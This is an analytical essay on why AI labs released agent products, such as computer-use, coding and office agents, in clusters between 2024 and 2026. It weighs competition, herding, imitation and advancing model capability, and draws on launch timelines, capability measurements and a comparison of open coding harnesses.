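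Merton's side can reasonably reply that nobody can count discoveries that were never made. The 37% comes from the example's hypothetical numbers. Estimating the real share requires assuming that the missing discoveries follow the same curve as the ones people made. The model also treats every discovery as equally likely, which is hard to believe.

More recent data are evidence against the Poisson model. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used citations to find groups of papers that had each displaced the same older paper, then compared the results with three other collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's. All four collections had a long tail, in which a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li, Lin and Wu concluded that multiples aren't independent of each other, but that Merton was still right about inevitability.

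Their own example of DNA shows how hard it is to establish independence. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on the double helix as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they finished their model, so the two papers don't count as independent discoveries.

A long tail can also arise because some discoveries attract many more people than others. Suppose 90 of 100 possible discoveries average 0.5 successful attempts each, and the other ten average 5.5. The overall average is still 1. About 55 of the 100 never happen, so Simonton would be right about discoveries in general, but Merton would be right about the popular ten, each of which has a 99.6% chance of happening.

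Modern estimates fit this mixed picture fairly well. Clancy reviews several studies in *How common is independent discovery?* and estimates that roughly 2–3% of scientific papers have an independent duplicate. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9%. Important work attracts more competition. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

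Clancy then estimates how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if a researcher drops it. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does within 20 years. With a 10% annual chance, which might apply to an important idea, this falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there are plenty of backup discoverers for the most important ideas, but not for the details.

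Software that carries out tasks for people was an obvious goal well before 2024, so agents in general are a good candidate for something somebody would have developed. A specific design, such as a browser agent that works from screenshots, is a weaker candidate. Even if somebody was bound to invent agents, it doesn't follow that labs had to sell them, just as two people can both work out how to build a telephone without either having to sell one.

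### How little a cluster changes the odds

A cluster of launches is useful evidence for competitive necessity only if it would have been much less likely under the other explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that necessity would produce launches this close together with probability 0.9, and herding with probability 0.8. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of necessity at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Reaching 90% would take 19 independent clusters of this kind.

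Using 0.8 for herding is reasonable if one lab has already launched. In the earlier information-cascade example, Lab B follows Lab A's launch 79% of the time, and every later lab then joins in. Before anyone has launched, however, the labs are just as likely to herd toward holding back. Someone explaining why labs rushed into agents at all, and not only why others joined the rush, could fairly use 0.5. That raises the chance of necessity to 64%, which still leaves considerable doubt.

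Clustering is better evidence against coincidence than for necessity. Suppose unconnected decisions would produce launches this close together only 5% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds between coincidence and necessity should then become 95% confident in necessity. But someone comparing coincidence with herding would become 94% confident in herding from the same launches. It's easy to rule out coincidence and then credit whichever other explanation one had in mind.

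The number of labs is weaker evidence than it seems, because labs that influence each other aren't independent cases. Anthropologists face a similar difficulty, called Galton's problem. If ten neighbouring societies share a custom, one may have invented it and nine borrowed it. In 1975, Simonton derived a way to calculate how many non-redundant cases such a sample contains.

A simpler formula is enough for the labs. Treat each lab's choice as a noisy measurement of whether agents are worth launching, and let r be the correlation between any two labs' errors. The effective number of independent measurements from n labs is:

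n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.8, the six labs' launches count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent launches, so they provide only slightly more evidence than one. Adding labs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number with the same correlation would count as only 1.25. If the correlation were 0.2, the six would count as three.

The formula assumes that every lab's measurement is equally noisy and that every pair has the same correlation, r. If one measurement has variance v, the average of n correlated measurements has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent ones has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

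Real labs won't fit these assumptions exactly, since two close rivals may influence each other much more than either influences a lab in another country. The correlation must also be between the labs' errors, not just their choices. Six accurate thermometers in the same room will agree closely because they are all measuring the same temperature, and that agreement is no reason to count them as one thermometer. They become redundant when they share a fault, such as when they come from the same badly calibrated batch.

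Counts of simultaneous discoveries can include many that were not independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classified 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of these had independent counterparts. The other 30 came from authors who had reported their findings in more than one paper.

### When companies converge on a poor bet

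Large technology companies have converged on disappointing products before. In spring 2016, Microsoft, Facebook and Google all announced major chatbot projects within about seven weeks. Microsoft released tools for building bots at the end of March, Facebook opened Messenger to bots in April, and Google announced Allo, a messaging app with a built-in assistant, in May.

A year later, Messenger had more than 100,000 bots, but that number reflected developers' enthusiasm more than the bots' abilities. In February 2017, the technology news outlet The Information reported that they could handle only about 30% of requests without human help. Facebook closed its own assistant, M, in January 2018, and Google closed Allo in March 2019.

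The companies were right that people would want to talk to computers, as the success of ChatGPT later showed, but they were early. Ogburn would probably say that they had the idea for the aeroplane but not the engine. The 2016 launches therefore count against the view that a cluster of launches shows the technology is ready.

The metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds, attracted an even more expensive rush. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In January 2022, Microsoft presented its $68.7 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard as partly a way into the metaverse. Disney and the Chinese company Tencent both set up units for related work that year.

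Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, had operating losses of $10.2 billion in 2021 and $13.7 billion in 2022. In October 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, compared with Meta's original goal of 500,000 by the end of the year. In early 2023, Microsoft closed its virtual meeting platform AltspaceVR, and Disney and Tencent disbanded their units in the field, while Meta stayed in it.

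At the time, someone could have used clustering to argue that chatbots or the metaverse were inevitable. But these two waves were chosen because they disappointed, so they can't show how often such waves fail. Phone makers also converged on touchscreens after the iPhone appeared in 2007, and customers bought them in enormous numbers. The failures show only that companies, including some that later launched agents, can converge on a poor bet.

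### Observations that would separate the explanations

The metaverse also suggests that companies' responses to a disappointing product are a better test than their launch dates. Companies that were following others should quit once respected rivals do, whereas a company that believes its own evidence has a reason to continue. Exits can still share an outside cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which gave many companies a reason to cut long-term projects regardless of what their rivals were doing.

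Agents take time to develop, so a lab that launched soon after a rival may have started work before the rival's launch, which would rule out some kinds of copying. But the lab may already have heard about the rival's plans from a leak or a new employee, so the relevant date is when it first had that information.

Isolated labs would be more revealing, since they couldn't converge by learning from each other. Clancy describes two historical cases in which isolated researchers diverged. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy research fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on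 the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

These examples suggest that some convergence depends on contact, though they concern what researchers chose to study rather than what companies sold. Frontier labs are also far less isolated. The closest available test is whether labs with less access to their rivals' work developed similar products at similar times.

A firm may lack agents because it was already short of money or researchers. To judge whether staying out hurt it, we should compare how it did after its rivals launched with what its earlier record would have suggested. Investors often fund a product before it has customers, so early funding doesn't show that investors set the direction. Funding that continued long after customers failed to appear would be stronger evidence that they did.

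The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect if it were the main cause.

| Observation | Competitive necessity | Herding | Investor narrative | Roadmap imitation | Common technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab stays out | It loses customers, money or staff to rivals with agents | It does about as well as the others, or better if agents sell badly | It struggles to raise money even if its customers stay | It loses little unless the rival's design was good | It misses new sales but keeps most existing customers |
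| Time between a rival's launch and the lab's own | Short where they share customers, even if the product is unfinished | At least as long as it takes to build an agent | Depends more on funding rounds than on the rival's launch | At least as long as it takes to copy the design | Often too short for the lab to have started in response |
| Labs can't learn from each other | They converge only if they face the same demand from customers | They make different choices more often | They converge if their funders believe the same story | Their designs differ | They still develop agents at about the same time |
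| Order of money and customers | Customers move to agents, or are clearly about to, before most of the money arrives | No fixed order | Money arrives well before customers | No fixed order | Agents improve in tests before much of either arrives |
| A rival's agent fails and the rival leaves | The lab stays while other rivals threaten its business | The lab soon leaves too | The lab leaves when funders lose interest | The lab drops that design and may copy another | The lab stays if its own agent works |

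## The launch record from 2024 to 2026

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to offer a public test of computer use, which let its model Claude operate a computer through the screen. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and lists scrolling, dragging and zooming among its difficulties. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude completed 14.9% from screenshots, or 22.0% when it could take more steps, while the next-best system completed 7.8%.

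The table lists the main launches from then on, and what became of some of the products.

| Date | Product | Company | Form at launch | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 22, 2024 | Computer use | Anthropic | Public test for developers | |
| Dec 11, 2024 | Project Mariner, Jules | Google | Prototypes for chosen testers | Google opened both more widely in May 2025 |
| Jan 23, 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | Research preview | OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent |
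| Feb 24, 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic | Limited research preview | |
| Mar 6, 2025 | Manus | Butterfly Effect | Invitation-only preview | |
| Apr 16, 2025 | Codex CLI | OpenAI | Open-source program | |
| May 16, 2025 | Codex in the cloud | OpenAI | Research preview | |
| Jun 25, 2025 | Gemini CLI | Google | Open-source preview | |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 | Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu | Downloadable models trained for agent work | |
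| Jul 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Release to paying users | OpenAI now marks the launch page "outdated" |
| Dec 1, 2025 | Doubao phone assistant | ByteDance | Preview on a ZTE phone | Several large apps soon restricted it |
| Jan 12, 2026 | Claude Cowork | Anthropic | Research preview | Anthropic merged it with Claude's chat product |
| Late Jan 2026 | OpenClaw (Clawdbot from Nov 2025) | Peter Steinberger, a lone developer | Open-source program | |
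| Mar 9, 2026 | Copilot Cowork | Microsoft | Announcement | |
| Jul 9, 2026 | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | Release | |
| About Sep 2026 | Muse | Meta | Release to consumers | |
| Sep 2026 | Dots | OpenAI | Release to expensive subscriptions | |
| Sep 15, 2026 | Doubao Work | ByteDance | Announcement | |

### Four waves rather than one

Computer use and Muse launched almost two years apart, so "near-simultaneous" describes the whole record only loosely. It fits better within each type of product. Agents that operate a screen arrived between October 2024 and January 2025, and coding agents for the terminal between February and June 2025. Most of the office agents came in 2026. The always-on assistants followed late that summer, when The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, published the editorial *Six Agent Announcements in Seven Weeks, Compared With DeepSeek's Model Release* (2026).

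Anthropic seems to have started two of these waves, with computer use and Claude Code. If three labs were equally likely to come first each time, one of them would lead both waves one time in three, so this is hardly evidence that the others were following a leader. Counting Cowork as the start of the office wave would lower the chance to one in nine, which might suggest that they were, but ChatGPT agent was already producing spreadsheets and slideshows six months before Cowork.

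The dates also depend on what counts as a launch. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind presented two prototypes: Mariner, which worked inside the Chrome browser, and Jules, a coding agent. Only trusted testers could use Mariner. SiliconANGLE (2024) covered the announcement on December 11, though the New Zealand edition, Hassabis (2024), carries the next day's date. Google's entry came 50 days after computer use if prototypes count, and five months after that if only public access counts.

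Two of the products later became part of larger ones. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent after 175 days. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), many of the requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, a separate tool that analysed sources and wrote reports but couldn't operate a website, so OpenAI combined the two. Cowork was a separate product for 248 days. In both cases the company kept the ability, so neither merger shows how labs behave when a respected rival gives up on agents. None of the frontier labs in the table has given up on them.

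### Was there time to copy?

If a lab launches an agent so soon after a rival that it couldn't have built one in the time between, it was probably already working on its own. A longer gap means the lab had time to copy its rival, but doesn't show that it did.

| Earlier launch | Later launch | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Mariner prototype | 50 |
| Computer use | Operator | 93 |
| Claude Code | Manus | 10 |
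| Claude Code | Codex CLI | 51 |
| Claude Code | Gemini CLI | 121 |
| Cowork | Copilot Cowork | 56 |
| Cowork | ChatGPT Work | 178 |

Companies rarely disclose how long a product took to build, but Anthropic reportedly built Cowork in about a week and a half (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). At that pace, every gap in the table except possibly Manus's was long enough for one company to copy another's product.

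But Cowork is close to a best case, because Anthropic already had a model that could do the work and Claude Code, which supplied most of what Cowork needed. The figure shows how quickly a company can build a new interface for an existing agent. Training a model to use a computer takes much longer, and the evidence suggests that the labs did this in parallel. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in December 2024 that the company had spent the past year investing in models that could take action for the user, which means Google began many months before anyone outside Anthropic saw computer use. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) traces Operator's model to years of research.

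Press reports from the time support OpenAI's claim of long development, a claim companies like to make about their products. In February 2024, eight months before Anthropic released computer use, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing agents that would take over a customer's device. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI planned to release one, code-named Operator, in January. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) also reports that OpenAI had made clear it would not release its agent until 2025. OpenAI had plenty of time to redesign a screen in the 93 days between Anthropic's demonstration and Operator's launch, but the project must have begun earlier.

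The terminal agents are a harder case. *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) reported the release of Codex CLI alongside the models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December, before Claude Code came out, so it didn't train o3 in response. But it could have written Codex CLI, the small program around the model, in the 51 days between the two agents' releases. Willison (2025) wrote that Codex CLI looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code.

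The choice of a terminal is informative because it wasn't obvious. Willison (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, admitted to having assumed that terminal tools would always be a niche interest, until he heard from people spending hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code. Yet three labs had one within four months. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) was already describing work alongside such tools as "an industry norm" in May, 81 days after Claude Code appeared. A better model makes some kind of coding agent possible, but it doesn't tell anyone to put it in a plain text window. It looks as if OpenAI and Google learned from how programmers took to Claude Code. (They could have got the idea elsewhere, since an open-source coding assistant called Aider had run in the terminal since 2023.)

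So one part of a product can be parallel work while another part is imitation. Asking whether Operator or Codex CLI "was copied" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Six office products in four months

The most striking cluster came in early 2026, when six companies built the same product for office workers within four months, according to the technology site The New Stack. A summary on daily.dev names the companies as Anthropic, Perplexity, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It attributes the rush to Claude Code, whose popularity with developers led every lab to wonder why only developers should have such a tool.

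Anthropic launched Cowork, which works on files in a folder the user chooses. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), published at the launch, noted that AI companies were racing to sell such software while businesses still struggled to see productivity gains.

Microsoft's entry shouldn't count as a separate case. Kahn (2026) reported that Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on top of Claude Cowork, which explains how it could announce the product only 56 days after Claude Cowork. Microsoft made some choices of its own, such as running the agent in the cloud and connecting it to a customer's company data, but it did not independently discover that it could build a good office agent. VentureBeat wondered whether the two products would compete or serve as two channels for the same technology.

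Perplexity, a search company, also used Claude Opus for the core reasoning of its agent. So at most four of the six companies' launches could be separate evidence about what models were able to do. All six can still count as evidence about the business decision to sell an office agent, since Microsoft and Perplexity could both have declined. But the six decisions weren't independent if Claude Code's success prompted all of them, as The New Stack says.

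The phrase "the same product" is also somewhat inexact. *The Great Agent Convergence*, a rewrite of the article, calls the specifications startlingly similar and says all the agents could read local files, but Copilot Cowork's main selling point was that it ran in Microsoft's cloud. The four-month boundary is a little arbitrary too. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026) covered OpenAI's most direct equivalent of Cowork in July, 178 days after Cowork and well outside the window, so OpenAI belongs in the cluster only because of an earlier release.

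The cluster is still real, because many large companies decided to sell office agents in the first half of 2026. But their decisions provide far fewer than six independent tests of whether the time was right for such products.

### The Chinese launches

Chinese companies are a little closer to the isolated labs that would make a good test. Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially sell their models in mainland China, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. If agents appeared there at about the same time anyway, that would favour a technical cause.

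Manus launched ten days after Claude Code, too soon to be a response to it. It could search the web, write files and run code on a computer in the cloud. Its makers ran it on Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese models could do. But it does show that a small company outside the frontier labs could see the same opportunity and build a harness for it.

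The models of July 2025 are better evidence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on July 11, Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder on July 22, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on July 28. The companies trained all three to use tools over many steps. Training a large model from scratch takes longer than the 17 days between the first and last release, so no company can have started its model in response to another's release. They may all have been responding to something earlier, such as DeepSeek's published recipe for reasoning training in January or Claude Code in February. The dates fit either explanation. The recipe would count as the common technical cause, since anyone could read it, whereas a response to Claude Code would mean the companies were following another lab's product.

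ByteDance's phone assistant took an approach that American labs had not. Running on a device made by ZTE, it could operate other companies' apps across the whole phone. WeChat and other apps soon restricted it. These restrictions were the obstacle, rather than the model's ability, because an agent needs the cooperation of whoever owns the things it acts on.

By September 2026 the Chinese market looked much like the American one. *AI办公给互联网巨头出了道难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba all reorganising to concentrate on office agents. Tencent opened its WorkBuddy to outside developers on September 2, Alibaba published the first month's results of its Qwen office agent on September 4, and ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, made a rare public appearance on September 15 to announce Doubao Work. Huxiu found that the products had become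 similar and differed mostly in where their users came from. Tencent's came from WeChat, and Alibaba's and ByteDance's came from their workplace apps, DingTalk and Feishu.

That convergence came eight months after Cowork, among companies that watch both each other and American companies. It therefore can't provide the evidence that an isolated case would.

### The same idea with weaker models

People had been trying to sell agents long before the labs did. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT launched, the startup Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that carried out typed requests by clicking through websites. A one-sentence request could replace ten or more clicks in the sales software Salesforce. Adept's pitch was nearly word for word the one OpenAI later used for Operator, but ACT-1 never became widely used.

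AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, followed in March 2023. It ran GPT-4 in a loop in which the model set itself subtasks, used tools and read the results, much as Codex does. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. But when people tried to use it for work, they found that it repeated itself, lost track of the goal and ran up bills.

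Humane and Rabbit made similar promises about devices that reached customers in April 2024. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 badge, was slow and often wrong, and the company stopped selling it the following February. The Rabbit R1 was meant to operate apps for its owner but worked with only four apps at launch.

Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, traces the history further back, through Microsoft's Cortana and Clippy to Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video. In Siegler's view, the failures had many causes, but the main one was that the technology wasn't good enough. It worked in a demonstration or two but broke everywhere else.

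These failures came in 2023, even though the idea and the loop were already public, enthusiasm was high, and companies had rivals. Working agents should have arrived two years earlier than they did if competition or a good story were enough to produce them.

Weak models failed so badly as agents because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 13% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 67%. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so they would finish more tasks than this calculation suggests. A chatbot user would barely notice the difference between the two models, but the first is useless as an agent and the second might be worth paying for. Agents can therefore seem to improve suddenly even when the underlying models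 are improving gradually.

### When agents began to work

Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) puts the turning point at the end of 2025. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 on November 24 to little attention, and in December Claude Code could suddenly finish tasks it couldn't before, some of them hours long. OpenAI released the similarly capable GPT-5.2-Codex on December 18. The two models came out 24 days apart, which is too short a time for either to have been a copy of the other.

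Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fit this account reasonably well. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-4, which AutoGPT used, had a horizon of about five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day as Claude Code, had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.5 had one of roughly five hours. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the results may not show how well an agent handles email.

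Growth this fast brings launch dates close together even if no lab is watching the others. If every lab's horizon doubles every d months, a lab whose models can handle tasks only a fraction f as long as the leader's will reach any given level d × log₂(1/f) months later. METR originally estimated, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a lab whose models handled tasks 85% as long as the leader's would be expected to launch about 51 days later, which is the gap between Claude Code and Codex CLI. The 121 days between Claude Code and Gemini CLI would correspond to about two thirds. Neither fraction was measured from OpenAI's or Google's models, but both are unremarkable gaps between close competitors. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, even a lab with half the leader's horizon would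 be less than four months behind.

There is more direct evidence that capability set the timing. Computer use came out with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mariner and Jules with Gemini 2.0, Operator with a new model of its own, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Codex CLI with o3 and o4-mini. Each of these agents appeared on the same day as a new model. Labs may bundle announcements to get more attention, but if they had simply been reacting to rivals, one would expect at least some of these launches to fall between model releases. (Gemini CLI did. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers could already use.)

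Hardly any of the commercial explanations apply to OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger wrote the first version in November 2025 as a personal project, with no customers to lose or funders to impress. It was an always-on assistant that took instructions through ordinary messaging apps, months before Muse or dots. AutoGPT had also been one developer's project and had attracted similar excitement, and the big difference between the two was the models they could use.

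The first of two weaknesses in the technical explanation is that several launches came too early for it. Anthropic released computer use 13 months before Stratechery's turning point and four months before it had a reasoning model of its own. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) presents Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the company's move into reasoning. Reasoning training may well have made agents good, but something other than readiness must explain why a lab would release an agent that failed most of the tasks it was tested on. Coding agents probably were ready earlier. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that its own engineers already found Claude Code indispensable, although it had an interest in saying so.

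The other weakness is that a good agent needs more than a good model. Stratechery credits much of December's improvement to changes in Claude Code's harness, since Opus 4.5 had been out for some time before people noticed anything special. In March 2026 it judged that Gemini was a strong model but that Google had not yet shipped a compelling harness. If a good model were enough, Google should have had an agent as good as its rivals'. Building a harness takes staff and money, and a company can decide not to commit them.

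### What a launch date leaves out

Many of the products in the table began as previews. A preview commits a lab to very little, because the lab can limit the number of users, charge a high price or withdraw the product without much embarrassment. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they released their screen agents early partly to learn from users. An early release makes sense for a lab that fears a rival, but also for one that has no rivals and wants to find out what breaks.

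Journalists gave other motives for some of the same events. Kahn described the April 2025 release of Codex CLI as part of OpenAI's effort to get ahead of its rivals, and Copilot Cowork as Microsoft's attempt to fight off growing competition in agents. He may be right about the companies, but Codex CLI would have come out on April 16 whether OpenAI feared Claude Code, was impressed by it, or just wanted a small program to demonstrate two new models that were ready that day.

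The table lists a lab as a late entrant whether it held back for a year after seeing its test results in 2025 or spent that year struggling to make an agent work.

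## How far the labs copied one another

The more the labs copied one another, the fewer independent cases their launches provide. Evidence of copying can come from source code, staff moves and records of who used whose model, but not from launch dates.

### Three harnesses compared

Labs rarely let outsiders see how they train their models, but several harnesses are public. For *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) read the code of three coding harnesses whose makers disagreed about what a harness should be. LangChain, a venture-backed company that makes developer tools, built planning, file storage and subagents (helpers that take on part of a task) into DeepAgents. Two engineers, Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, gave Pi four tools, a very short standing prompt and little else. DeepSeek built its harness, DSH, from about 230 plugins, so that a developer can replace even the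 loop.

Dai chose the three programs because of these differences. If people who disagree this much end up with similar designs, the similarity may come from the nature of the work. Dai read one fixed version of each program, followed the record of earlier changes, wrote two plugins for DSH and reproduced two bugs. Dai also listed the features that DeepAgents and Pi have in common, then checked DSH against the list.

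DeepAgents and Pi had been growing more alike. LangChain had dropped DeepAgents' built-in base prompt, cut its instructions on using tools, and taken planning out of the default setup. Pi had grown to 146,170 lines, although its core agent package still has only 2,368. Its makers once rejected subagents but now reserve a place for them in the design. They also once dismissed coaching for individual models but now maintain one of the most detailed public catalogues of models' quirks.

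All three harnesses share five features:

- The loop is small, easy to read or borrowed. Pi's loop file has 796 lines and DSH's has 515, while DeepAgents uses a loop from another LangChain product. None of the makers tries to compete on it.
- The harness adds to the record of a session instead of overwriting it, so it can replay the work later. DSH enforces this strictly, Pi less so, and DeepAgents only in part.
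- Quirks of particular models sit in their own profiles or catalogues, not in exceptions scattered through the program.
- The model first sees only the name, description and location of a set of instructions, and opens the full text if it needs it. In the earlier Codex example, a guide to drawing diagrams could take up one line of the prompt until the user asked for a diagram.
- Developers can replace or extend parts of the harness at clearly marked points.

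Dai describes three ways in which the teams came to share these features, and doesn't claim that they arrived at them independently. One is parallel discovery, where teams reach the same design from different problems. Pi's makers wanted a record that would survive crashes and LangChain's developers wanted to make saving progress more efficient, and both ended up adding to the record instead of rewriting it. Another is diffusion, which is easy here because the teams can read one another's code. The third is literal reuse. For example, the part of DSH that connects it to models from different companies depends on a package that Pi's makers published.

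The reuse is the most certain of these, since anyone can look up the dependency. It also weakens the check on DSH, because a harness that runs Pi's catalogue of model quirks can't be used to confirm that separate teams would each end up with such a catalogue.

The evidence for parallel discovery is weaker. Two teams can want a feature for different reasons and still get the idea from the same source. Plugins, settings files and append-only records are also decades older than language models, so experienced programmers might have used them in any kind of software.

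The bugs are weak evidence that DeepAgents and Pi were developed separately. Copied code brings its bugs with it, but the serious bugs Dai found in the two were similar in kind, not the same. DeepAgents treated "//secrets" and "/secrets" as different folders in some permission checks, although the computer treats them as one. Pi could treat a temporary limit on requests as a sign that its history was too long, and then permanently replace the history with a summary.

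None of the three harnesses produces a record that an outsider could check for tampering without trusting the program that made it. Researchers have proposed protocols that partly do this, so the idea was available. Dai, who discloses a research interest in the subject, thinks the record is missing because all three harnesses serve a developer sitting at a terminal, who doesn't need one. If that is right, the teams converged on what one type of customer wanted, and harnesses developed in banks or hospitals might look different.

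Three programs are a small sample, and a single analyst read them, with AI agents helping to find the relevant code. Dai read DSH less closely than the other two. The study covers only well-known projects, so it leaves out any harness that had a different design and failed. Dai also didn't read Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, so DeepSeek is the only frontier lab in the study.

Claude Code is a serious omission because DeepAgents and Pi may both derive from it. In its notes on DeepAgents, LangChain names Claude Code as the main inspiration and describes the project as an attempt to work out what made Claude Code so general. Zechner wrote in late 2025 that he built Pi partly because Claude Code had filled up with features he had no use for. Although LangChain wanted to generalise Claude Code and Zechner wanted to strip it down, two harnesses that began as responses to the same product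 will probably resemble each other even if their makers never speak.

*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) surveys the large companies' coding programs that Dai left out. By April 2026, all the major ones offered an agent with access to a terminal, files and tests. They also asked for human approval before high-impact actions, kept some long-term memory, ran several agents in parallel, and came with "a strong story about safety and audit". Dai's findings are a reason not to assume that such a story describes a working feature.

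The survey shows that the labs' agents resemble one another, but it doesn't trace who copied whom. It does credit Devin with setting a pattern that competitors now follow. The startup Cognition demonstrated Devin, a coding agent, in March 2024, almost a year before Claude Code launched. The resemblance has limits, though, since Google's AlphaEvolve generates many versions of a program, scores them and builds on the best, which is quite unlike handing a task to an assistant.

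### Published methods and shared standards

Labs can become alike just by reading the same papers. In October 2022, researchers from Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Codex runs essentially the same loop.

A year later, a Princeton group released SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model real problem reports from software projects and checks its fixes with hidden tests. Bhati reports that the best system at the time solved about 2% of the problems. In 2024 the same group published SWE-agent, a harness with commands designed for a model instead of a person, and it solved 12.5%. By April 2026 the best score had reached 78.4%, on a filtered version of the benchmark that OpenAI helped produce.

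Bhati concludes that harnesses account for most of the rise in scores, but the scores can't establish that because the models improved too. Still, it was publicly known by May 2024, nine months before Claude Code, that a model could do several times better on real programming work with the right harness, so a lab didn't need to see a rival's product to learn this.

A shared benchmark also gives labs the same goal. If every lab wants a high score on SWE-bench, every lab will train its models to edit files and run tests. The labs would then converge without directly copying one another, much like the investors who all sell when interest rates rise.

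Copying is easier to see in common standards. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Connecting six agents to 100 services could take 600 separate connectors without a standard, but only 106 implementations with one, because each agent and each service has to support it only once. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. Google announced its support in April, the same month it published Agent2Agent, its own standard for messages between agents.

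AGENTS.md is a file of instructions for coding agents working on a project, much as README.md is an introduction to the project for people. OpenAI and several other companies promoted it as a common format in August 2025, though Claude Code already read a similar file called CLAUDE.md. Dai treats the spread of AGENTS.md as plain imitation.

These standards made it easier to launch an agent late, since a newcomer could use connectors that other companies had already written. Some later launches may therefore have happened because rivals had reduced the work involved, not because staying out had become riskier.

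The standards also show that the labs could coordinate when it suited them. As in a stag hunt, a company gains little by leaving a standard that everyone else uses. This doesn't show that the labs could have agreed to hold agents back, because that choice may have been a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by launching whatever the others do.

### People and companies that changed hands

Some knowledge never appears in a paper or a public repository, and it moves between labs when people change jobs. Shunyu Yao, for example, co-wrote the ReAct, SWE-bench and SWE-agent papers. Yao joined OpenAI in 2024, worked on its agent Operator, and in December 2025 became chief AI scientist at Tencent, a Chinese company that now sells agents.

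Four other moves brought people with experience of building agents into much larger companies.

| Date | Who moved | New company | A later agent from that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2024 | Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and some colleagues | Amazon | Nova Act, Mar 2025 |
| Jul 2025 | Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some colleagues | Google | Antigravity, Nov 2025 |
| Dec 2025 | Manus, the whole company | Meta | Muse, about Sep 2026 |
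| Feb 2026 | Peter Steinberger, creator of OpenClaw | OpenAI | Dots, Sep 2026 |

Amazon's Nova Act operated a web browser, as Adept's ACT-1 had in 2022. Some of the same people worked on both, so the two are not separate inventions.

Windsurf made coding software, and OpenAI had tried to buy it. When that deal collapsed, Google hired Mohan and part of the research team, and Cognition bought what was left a few days later. Two competitors thus divided one startup's knowledge between them. But Google had released Gemini CLI 16 days before it hired Mohan, so the hiring can't explain why Google entered the market for coding agents, and at most explains what it did next.

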